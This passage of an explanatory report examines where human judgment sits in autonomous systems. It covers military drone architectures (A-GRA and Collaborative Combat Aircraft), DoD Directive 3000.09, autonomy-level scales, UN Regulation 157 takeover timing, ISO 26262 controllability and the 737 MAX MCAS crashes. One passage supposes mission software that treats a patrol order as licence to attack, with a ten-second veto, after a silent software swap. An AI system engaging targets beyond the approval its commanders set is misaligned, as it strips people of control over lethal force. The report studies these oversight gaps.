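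Version 2 of the framework uses the term "performer" for whatever carries out an activity, whether a person, an organisation, an automated system or a combination of these. An architect can therefore draw "select target" as an activity without yet deciding whether a human or a program does it. JAUS left the same choice open for its commander components.

In the late 2000s, a group of researchers from NATO countries proposed adding a Human View to the existing views in architecture frameworks. They argued that the frameworks described equipment and information flows in detail but gave human factors specialists nowhere to record what people would need. Programmes prepare architecture descriptions early, when changes are still cheap. If these descriptions leave out staffing and training, engineers may build a station for two operators and only later discover that it needs three.

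The Human View has eight parts:

| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| Concept | How people fit into the system as a whole |
| Constraints | Limits such as available staff, health hazards and human abilities |
| Tasks | The work people do, and how designers divided it between people and machines |
| Roles | Each job's responsibilities, authority and required skills |
| Human network | How people communicate and form teams |
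| Training | The instruction needed for each role |
| Metrics | How to measure human performance |
| Human dynamics | How the other parts change over time, for example as workload rises |

The tasks and roles parts are the most useful for oversight. For a fleet of drones, the tasks part could record that software chooses the route and a person approves it. The roles part could record that only the mission commander may approve a route over a town. The human dynamics part could include a simulation of what happens when ten approval requests arrive at once. These parts don't make approval compulsory, but they give reviewers something specific to challenge.

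Later frameworks adopted the idea only in part. DoDAF 2 added viewpoints for capabilities, services and projects, among others, but not for people. The Unified Architecture Framework, an industry successor that draws on both DoDAF and its British counterpart, has a set of personnel views covering roles, competences and the processes people carry out. These views overlap with the NATO proposal but do not reproduce its eight parts. SAE International's framework for unmanned systems is divided into conceptual, capabilities and interoperability views and has no separate view for people.

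### Could a product conform with no human decision?

The requirements depend on what each document applies to. A product conforms to JAUS by exchanging the right messages, and a program can send all of them. STANAG 4586 requires a station from which a person can run a mission, but this doesn't oblige the operator to decide anything during it. NATO's definition of an unmanned aircraft includes one that flies autonomously.

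An architecture framework governs the description of a system, so conformance does not apply to the machine itself. The licence terms in the Object Management Group's *Unified Architecture Framework (UAF) Domain Metamodel Version 1.1* likewise allow claims of conformance only for software that fully matches its compliance points.

| Document | Must the system have an operator interface? | Could it run with no human decision during a mission? |
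|---|---|---|
| JAUS | No | Yes |
| STANAG 4586 | Yes, in the control station | Probably, if it follows a plan made beforehand |
| DoDAF or the Human View | No, because they govern descriptions | Yes, and the Human View would make the absence easier to notice |

The "probably" for STANAG 4586 reflects the difference between routine flight and weapon use. The agreement includes messages for weapons as well as cameras, and a nation may require a person to authorise each release. In the United States, a separate policy, Directive 3000.09, sets the rules on human judgment over the use of force, whichever interface standard a weapon uses.

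## Where does human judgment sit when combat autonomy software can be swapped?

JAUS and STANAG 4586 let one company's control station command another company's vehicle. The US Air Force has since made a similar separation inside the aircraft with its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which separates the software that keeps the aircraft flying from the software that decides what it does in a fight. The Air Force is using A-GRA for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a family of uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), the Air Force eventually wants at least 1,000 CCAs, for missions that include strike, and one crewed aircraft could command several.

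### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

According to the Department of the Air Force's slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft maker supplies the flight autonomy, which performs the primary flight functions. A software company supplies the mission autonomy, which handles tactics and the mission as a whole. Both have to comply with A-GRA, and the aircraft maker integrates the two. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* adds that the consortium behind A-GRA, which includes the Air Force, also wrote a development kit for the software companies.

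Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol an area. The mission software would decide where to fly and which aircraft to track, then send manoeuvre commands across the interface to the flight software, which would turn them into movements of the control surfaces and keep the drone from stalling. NASREM had divided planning from motor control in much the same way. With A-GRA the division is also commercial, because different companies can own the mission software and the flight software, and the Air Force can replace one without the other.

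The main technical benefit concerns airworthiness, the official judgment that an aircraft is safe to fly. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* says that the separation allows rapid updates to mission software without affecting airworthiness. This is reasonable for flight safety, since a new tactic doesn't change the code that prevents a stall. But an airworthy aircraft can still attack the wrong target, and the software that the Air Force can change fastest is also the software that would propose or choose targets.

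### "Mission autonomy sold separately"

The Air Force adopted A-GRA largely to change how it buys software. In a briefing, the Department of the Air Force (2024) described more than 20 years of work on dozens of open standards by separate offices and industry groups that had little contact with one another. Meanwhile, a company that kept an aircraft's software private could control later changes to it, which the Air Force calls "vendor lock".

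Colonel John Dayton, who was in charge of mission systems architecture, summed up the alternative as "mission autonomy sold separately" (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). The Air Force released the standard in July 2026 through its portal, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. According to a press summary on the portal, five companies compete to supply the software, and the Air Force chooses the airframe and software separately.

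The 2025 slides contain little about the people who will command the drones. One promised benefit is a "common user experience", which would help a pilot who switches between types of drone. Another is reduced manpower, which may refer to maintenance crews as much as to operators.

### Which messages carry an approval or an abort?

Operators' commands probably use a related standard, the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI). Open Arsenal's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)* lists autonomy among the fields whose architectures draw on it. The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) contains version 2.5, which was released on 22 January 2026 and covers both commands and the data other systems use to follow what is happening. A schema file defines the messages, and a second document describes the patterns systems use to exchange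 them.

A programme can adopt only the UCI messages it needs, so a particular drone may not support an "approve" or "abort" message even if the schema includes one. The Air Force's public overviews of A-GRA and UCI do not identify which messages carry a commander's approval or abort on the CCA, or specify whether the mission software has to wait for an approval or merely accept one. That difference decided whether the delivery robot had an approval gate. These details would have to come from the detailed specification, the CCA programme's own selection of messages and its contracts.

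### What the Air Force tested

In February 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* announced that RTX Collins had put its software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Shield AI had put its own on Anduril's YFQ-44A. The release said that both companies had started semi-autonomous flight testing. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* contradicted this, reporting that Anduril and Shield AI had not yet flown together. An Anduril executive said they would do so "very soon".

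The YFQ-42A's flight is better documented. Someone activated Collins's software, called Sidekick, from a console on the ground. A human operator then sent mission commands directly to the aircraft, which General Atomics said carried them out accurately for more than four hours. The company did not say how many commands the operator sent, or whether the aircraft ever waited for approval. Its description would fit an operator who steered the aircraft closely with 200 detailed commands or one who sent three and left nearly everything to the software.

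*Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) lists a test in which Anduril's YFQ-44A flew under Shield AI's software, Hivemind, and switched mid-flight to Anduril's own, Lattice. Northrop Grumman's Model 437 flew a combat air patrol and target engagement manoeuvres under Hivemind before returning to Northrop's software, Prism. These short accounts leave out who ordered the switch and what the operator saw during it. Those details matter for supervision because a person who has learned how one program reacts to a threat may misjudge what its replacement will do.

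In August 2025, before these flights, Dayton said that replacing a human-machine interface, once a four-month job, had taken less than five hours "in the lab" with A-GRA. This is the figure most relevant to the operator, but it measures only the replacement time, not whether operators understood the drone any better afterwards or how long they needed to learn the new screen.

The CCA programme moved quickly in the autumn of 2026. By September, General Atomics' drone was flying with crewed fighters, though full teaming trials were still to come (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). The Air Force was also preparing to use CCAs in a large exercise for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). In October, a third type, Northrop's YFQ-48A, made its first fully autonomous flight,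 weeks after officials announced a goal of having 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*).

Two of the autumn tests concern the commander's job. In October the Air Force demonstrated tactical control of a YFQ-44A from an F-22 fighter in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November several CCAs using Hivemind flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). A fighter pilot commanding a formation has to watch several drones while flying an aircraft, whereas the person in command in February sat at a console on the ground and watched one drone.

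### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The policy does not fix how much human judgment is "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition. The policy allows such weapons. When the department released the 2023 version, the official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

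A commander can also exercise judgment well before the shot, for example by choosing the area, the hours and the kinds of target, which Baum and Laux would call anticipatory control. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) describes growing international agreement that judgment before deployment counts, but argues that any use of force must still involve a minimum of human agency.

The directive also requires the operator's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. If a system is changed after operational testing, it must be tested again to check that the changes have not weakened critical safety features.

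The Department of Defense also requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, with some exceptions. Breaking Defense described one added in 2023 for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, provided they target equipment and not people. A CCA that shot down an incoming missile to protect itself might qualify, but one that attacked a crewed fighter would be much less likely to.

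On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One of its aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter a week after the signing, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* confirms that the January 2023 version was still the latest when the president signed the memorandum. The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, but public sources don't make clear whether the department has issued the new version.

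Part of the debate is about what counts as a weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile. This could be a large change for A-GRA. If mission software counted as a weapon system in its own right, the department might have to review each new package separately from the aircraft that carries it.

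### A change of software overnight

The directive puts a duty on the people who design, buy and use a weapon, while A-GRA makes parts from different companies fit together. A drone could comply with the interface and still fall short of the directive, which can happen when somebody replaces the software.

Suppose a pilot commands four drones whose mission software proposes each target and waits for consent. Overnight, a maintenance crew replaces it with another company's software, which treats the order to patrol as permission to attack any hostile aircraft in the area and gives the pilot ten seconds to veto each attack. Unless the programme requires software to wait for consent, both packages could use the same interface correctly. The airframes are unchanged and still airworthy, and the pilot's screen may look much the same.

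In Baum and Laux's terms, the pilot moves from in the loop to on the loop. The drones also change category under the directive, because they can now select and engage targets without further intervention. A drone's category therefore depends on which software it is running and how that software is configured, and an approval that specifies only the aircraft would omit both.

If the approval gate is part of the mission software, replacing that software also removes the gate. A gate in the aircraft's own weapon controls would stay in place, and could block any supplier's software from releasing a missile without a valid approval from a person. NASREM's separate safety system used a similar idea. The drawback of a fixed gate is that a drone with a jammed radio could not shoot even when its commander would have wanted it to. The public overviews of A-GRA do not show which side of the interface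 the CCA's gate is on, or whether the CCA has one.

### Does modularity help or hurt oversight?

Modularity could make oversight much easier to improve. If pilots keep confusing one drone's proposed target with another's, a five-hour software replacement lets the Air Force fix the display within days, and another company can supply the fix if the original one is slow. Buyers can compare several mission packages on the same aircraft and reject those that operators find hard to predict. The mid-flight switches suggest that if new software behaves strangely, a commander might be able to return the drone to an older package that people trust. With a closed system, operators could be stuck with a bad display for years, and the Air Force would have no quick way to correct faults found in a strict review.

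The opposing argument also rests on speed. Open Arsenal advertises that it can send new behaviours to the entire uncrewed fleet simultaneously, and a mistake in those behaviours would spread just as fast. If five companies each released an update every three months, the department would have 20 new versions a year to examine, or 60 combinations across three types of aircraft. Changes to displays would add more. Because the autonomy software is separate from the flight software, engineers should not have to repeat many of the flight safety tests. The separation does less to reduce the testing of human judgment, which requires trials with real operators under a realistic workload. There may also be pressure to give the operator less to do. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that as AI speeds up combat, commanders may come to see the human in a team of drones as a bottleneck.

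There is still little evidence for either side. The first rests largely on a laboratory figure for how quickly engineers can replace an interface, and no published result shows whether the replacement helped anyone supervise a drone. The second is supported by the memorandum's push for faster deployment, but there is no publicly known case of a CCA flying with tactics that reviewers had not examined. The second worry seems more pressing, because the Air Force has already demonstrated fast software changes, while the public record does not show how the department retests or reviews a CCA after one. Reviewing each combination of software, display and number of drones per pilot would remove much of this worry, but if the review covers only the aircraft, an update could change the pilot's role without anyone having checked for that effect.

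## How do autonomy levels and safety ratings count on a person to step in?

A reviewer can notice that an update has changed a pilot's role only if someone has written down what the role was. Autonomy levels, which grade how a system divides work between person and machine, are a common shorthand for that role. Assurance levels can also depend on people, though less visibly, because a failure usually does less harm if someone can step in.

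### What three scales ask of the person

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the best-known scale in a 1978 study of undersea robots for the US Navy. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided | The whole job up to that point |
| 2 | Works out the options | Choosing one |
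| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Following the suggestion or ignoring it |
| 4 | Selects an action | Deciding whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and does it if the person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | Vetoing |
| 7 | Does the whole job, then reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | Asking |
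| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | Waiting to hear |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job, and whether to report | Nothing |

At level 5 the system needs a person's approval to act, while at level 6 the person can only veto the action. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind. From level 7 upwards the person cannot affect the current decision, and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. The scale doesn't specify how long the person has to veto, so "in time to stop it" could mean an hour or half a second.

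A single scale also ignores how hard the job is. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), written by a working group from government and industry, tried to correct this by using three axes: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment, and "human independence", or how little the system relies on people. Together, these give the system's "contextual autonomous capability". A robot that circles an empty car park all day without help would score high on human independence and low on the other two axes. A robot that searches a collapsed building but asks its operator for advice every ten minutes would score the opposite way.

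ALFUS treats the person mainly as a source of help, and a robot scores higher the less help it needs. The score is useful for planning how many operators to hire, but it doesn't measure oversight. A robot that never requests help can get the same score whether its operator has a live map and a stop button or neither.

The scale in widest public use is J3016, which SAE International first published in 2014 to classify driving automation. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has adopted its levels, which divide the work roughly as follows:

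| Level | What the automation does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Stay engaged and watch the road at all times |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Be ready to take over when asked, without having to watch the road |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Nothing while the system is driving in those conditions |
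| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

The conditions in which a system can drive, such as motorways in dry weather, are its operational design domain. J3016 is a classification, so it sets no pass mark. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do. A Level 3 label therefore records what the manufacturer expects of users, but is not evidence that they can do it.

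That expectation is quite demanding. Under the definition in Hogan Lovells' *The Road to Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the Level 3 user must respond both to the system's requests and to failures elsewhere in the vehicle that affect driving. For example, a user who is answering emails at 100 km/h is expected to notice that the suspension has broken.

### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, turned the Level 3 expectation into detailed requirements. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

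When the system reaches the limits of what it can handle, it issues a "transition demand", a warning that tells the driver to take over. The sequence is then:

1. The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver.
2. Within four seconds, the warning has to escalate and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
3. If the driver takes the controls, the system switches off.
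4. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at the normal limit then takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. If the car or the system has a severe failure, the manoeuvre can begin at once, and the driver may get no useful warning.

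The system also has to check that the driver is available to respond. It monitors whether the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and checks for signs of alertness such as blinking and deliberate head movements. If it detects too few of these signs over 30 seconds, it warns the driver. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

The driver is the first fallback, and stopping the car is the second. Stopping is much better than leaving the car uncontrolled, but a car standing in a motorway lane is still in danger. The ten-second rule sets how long the car must normally wait for the driver to take over before it begins to stop. It doesn't guarantee that a driver who has been watching a film can understand the traffic within that time.

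UN Regulation No. 171 covers Level 2 systems, which assist a driver with steering and speed together. Under this regulation, the driver always remains responsible and must constantly monitor the road and the system.

In its safety study of automated lane centring, NHTSA assumed that a Level 1 or Level 2 system switches itself off when its sensors detect that the driver isn't engaged, as products on the market did. One system's owner's manual indicated that this could happen within five seconds. Control then passes to a driver who was just detected as inattentive. The study listed improper transfer of control as a separate hazard, and one of its two methods of analysis identified a case in which neither the driver nor the car is steering. Some designs reduce this danger by also stopping the car.

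### Should engineers use levels at all?

In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argued that the levels focused designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator should work together.

The board also thought the levels misdescribed real systems. A drone might hold its altitude without help, propose a route for approval and leave the choice of target entirely to a person, which would put it at several levels at once. The division of work can also change between take-off and attack, or between the pilot of one aircraft and the commander of twenty. The board wanted designers to list the decisions in a mission, state whether a person or a computer makes each one in each phase and at each rank, and set out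 the trade-offs, such as efficiency against thoroughness.

Part of this objection applies only to scales that give a whole machine one number. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed separate ratings for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The drone above could then rate high for analysis and low for choosing targets. There is also some evidence that levels predict how people perform. Linda Onnasch and colleagues reviewed 18 experiments in 2014 and found that, in general, more automation improved people's performance in routine work but worsened it when the automation failed.

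Levels are also useful for deciding which rules apply. A regulator needs to say which cars fall under Regulation 157 and which under 171, and a driver needs to know whether reading a book is allowed. A list of 40 decisions, each assigned to a person or computer, would not help much with either. J3016 also avoids some of the board's criticism because it bases its levels on who does which part of the driving.

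For design, the board's case is stronger than the case for levels, but for law and public information it is weaker. Levels do harm when they replace the description. Readers would have learned more about the "semi-autonomous" CCA flights from a list of decisions than from the label.

### How an alert driver lowers a safety rating

Unlike autonomy levels, which mention the person, safety ratings include the person only as a number in a sum. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the car industry's standard for preventing harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It isn't a law, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that following it strengthens a manufacturer's position in a lawsuit over a defect.

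Analysts start by listing possible malfunctions and the driving situations in which each could cause harm. They then rate each combination on three scales:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries)
- exposure, or how often the situation arises, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently)
- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control)

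Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, quote ISO 26262's definition of controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". Here, "the driver" means an average driver who is in a suitable condition to drive and has ordinary training.

The three ratings determine the standard's assurance level, called the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Schildbach shows that this is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower, or any of the three is zero, the manufacturer needs only its ordinary quality management. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives examples: a car that steers itself by mistake can be rated D, a failed rear-view camera B, and the loss of both rear lights A.

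Suppose a lane-centring motor fails and pulls the steering wheel towards the next lane on a busy road. Somebody could die, so severity is S3. Drivers use busy roads all the time, so exposure is E4. The rating now depends entirely on the driver:

| Drivers who could avoid the harm | Controllability | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 90 per cent | C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |
| 90 to 99 per cent | C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
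| 99 per cent or more | C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |

The manufacturer can get the lower rating by making the fault easier to resist. NHTSA's lane-centring study mentions limiting the motor's turning force, for example to 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can overpower it. That is about the force of a 1.6-kilogram weight hanging from the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. If nearly all drivers can hold the wheel against it, an analyst could justify C1, which would lower the rating from D to B. The limit may also leave the system unable to steer through sharper curves.

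Lowering the rating from ASIL D to ASIL B raises the target rate for random hardware failures that would defeat a safety goal tenfold. Schildbach gives the targets as 10 failures per billion hours at D and 100 at B. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours, which means 4 failures a year at D and 40 at B. If 99 per cent of drivers avoid the harm, the 40 failures cause an accident about once every two and a half years. With nobody at the wheel, all 40 could cause accidents. Schildbach says actual products do far better than these targets, so the figures only illustrate how much of the safety comes from the driver.

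The 99 per cent figure is also hard to prove. If 20 test drivers all cope with the fault, that shows with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 86 per cent of drivers would. Showing 99 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 drivers without a failure. Manufacturers therefore probably rely on expert judgement and experience with similar faults for many C1 ratings.

### What happens when the driver is gone

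Schildbach expects controllability to generally rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be unable to control it at all. Some users might be blind or never have learned to drive. In its lane-centring study, NHTSA likewise rated highly automated vehicles C3, the most conservative value. At Level 2 it rated each hazard twice, once for an engaged driver and once for a driver who had stopped paying attention. It classed the second case as "foreseeable misuse", because human-factors research suggested that drivers cannot always take over immediately.

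Automating a car also affects parts that nobody has changed. Carmakers usually build automated cars on existing models, and they rated the steering and brakes of those models on the assumption that a driver would be present. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that engineers have to analyse these parts again, because the parts must now meet stricter requirements than they were designed for. This can make the whole vehicle more expensive.

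Switching off a faulty function is also no longer a safe response when a car has no driver. Schildbach describes a tacit assumption in ISO 26262 that a car reaches a safe state once a faulty function detects the fault and shuts down. This holds for power steering because the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort. In a driverless car, somebody or something else has to keep steering, so the designers need a backup.

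ISO 26262 lets developers meet a strict safety requirement without building every part to the strictest level. If two sufficiently independent parts can each meet the requirement, developers may split the rating between them, so two parts at ASIL B can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement. An alert driver thus lowers the rating required of a steering channel by as much as a second, independent channel does, but the manufacturer can test the second channel in a laboratory, and that channel doesn't get tired.

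Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the self-driving lorry company Torc Robotics, propose replacing the driver's reaction with a measure called transferability. It rates how reliably a vehicle can pass control from its main software to a backup and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. The classes run from T0, where the transfer is seamless, to T3, where no fallback is achievable.

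Shinde and colleagues also compare the class the designers claimed with the class the evidence supports in a particular place. A lorry with a T0 design might pull onto the hard shoulder when its main computer fails, but on a bridge with no shoulder it can only stop in its lane, which might be T2. They would consider the claim invalid for that road if the gap is two classes, unless the company changes the design or keeps the lorry off bridges. A similar check on human drivers would compare the controllability analysts assumed with what drivers actually do.

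### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Aircraft certification uses different ratings from ISO 26262, but a failure's rating can also depend on how the crew responds. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case in which an assumption about the crew's response failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, reconstructs the case in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

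The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted when either of the plane's two sensors measured too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

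Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake and classified the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four grades. This grade determined how strict the safety requirements were. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions, based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator:

- pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way
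- this would not take exceptional skill or strength
- pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls
- trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. The pilots felt the force on the control column and saw the trim wheel turn. Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement, so the pilots got none of the other alarms the failure would set off. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it repeated the assessment and kept the same grade.

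On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew brought it back up, but MCAS pushed it down again, and this cycle repeated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few movements, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

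A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and disconnected it again. The crew then flew to the destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. Boeing's assumed remedy could work, but even this crew did not apply it as directly as Boeing had expected.

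The FAA first responded by giving pilots more instructions. On 7 November it ordered that the flight manual include a description of the symptoms and an instruction to set the switches to cutout and leave them there.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar sensor failure just after take-off. Its crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the nose was already trimmed down, and the pilots had to keep pulling hard to stay level. The data show two brief electric trim adjustments about half a minute before impact, which are consistent with the switches being back on. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the plane dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

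The NTSB found that the pilots reacted differently on each of the three flights, and that none of the reactions matched Boeing's assumptions. It attributed this partly to the number of simultaneous alarms, which made it hard to tell which procedure came first. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the certification assumptions and what the crews had faced. The gap was foreseeable, because the FAA and the industry had jointly concluded in 2002 that no methods existed for estimating how likely human error was with a given design.

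The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. Two dealt with cases where manufacturers had assumed that pilots would respond to a failure immediately and correctly. They asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alarm that could accompany the failure, and to change designs, procedures or training where necessary. One covered the MAX and the other covered all other US-certified airliners. A third asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators. The remaining four asked it to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, write those methods into its rules, set standards for cockpit systems that show the crew what to do first, and then require such systems.

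Regulators had grounded the MAX in March 2019, and this time Boeing changed the software. Air101 (2019) reported FAA Deputy Administrator Dan Elwell as saying that MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and could act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The FAA made the new software and simulator training conditions of the aircraft's return to service in November 2020. In December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from certifying airliners that lacked modern crew-alerting systems, starting two years later. In 2022, Congress exempted two later MAX models on condition that Boeing add further safeguards to the fleet.

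The 2018 order relied on pilots much more than the 2020 changes did. It left the design unchanged and required pilots to diagnose the fault better, and the second crash came four months later. The 2020 changes made the fault much less likely to cause a dangerous movement, so less depended on how quickly the pilots understood it.

### Making a safety case without a driver

A manufacturer that can't rely on a driver has to show in some other way that its vehicle is safe. UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. According to *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), UL 4600 is meant for Levels 4 and 5, while ISO 26262 and its companion ISO 21448 were written for vehicles with human supervision.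 ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera fails to recognise a white lorry against a bright sky.

For a driverless taxi, one claim might be that the car stops safely if its main computer fails. The argument could be that a second computer has its own power supply and brake connection. The evidence might be 500 trials in which engineers disabled the first computer at different speeds, on roads with and without a shoulder. The safety case would also have to cover things drivers do that people don't think of as driving, such as smelling smoke, noticing a soft tyre or checking that a child's seat belt is fastened. The company has to assign each of these to a sensor, a mechanic or a remote employee. If it relies on a mechanic to check the tyres every morning, it needs evidence that the mechanic does so.

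UL 4600 can cover unforeseen technology because it does not prescribe a particular design or a fixed set of road tests, but the result depends heavily on how critically assessors read the safety argument. In the United States, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) listed UL 4600 with functional safety among the processes that could reduce risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities in the European Union approve driverless vehicles. Manufacturers could use a special scheme for small numbers, capped at 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle. The rules allow a remote intervention operator to help the vehicle from a distance, but not to drive it.

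In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for lifting the cap for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Nobody has to supervise the car, but people can still intervene in some ways. Testers must show that somebody outside can override the system or switch it off while the car is moving. They also check how the car responds when a person inside uses the controls, though the manufacturer declares what that response will be. The operating manual must name the people responsible for safe operation and give a plan for unexpected incidents.

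### What the UN adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved two parallel texts on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They do not cover driver assistance, which remains under UN Regulation 171.

Both texts divide automated features according to whether they need a person. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains the division. An "ADSF-1" feature needs a fallback user who can resume control on request, much like Level 3. The system must check that this user is ready before handing over control, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state if nobody responds. An "ADSF-2" feature works without a fallback user. In April 2026 SAE proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance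 and interpretation* (2026), clarifying that an ADSF-2 feature can't depend on a person to take over even when people are in the car. Under SAE's wording, both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving the conditions they were designed for.

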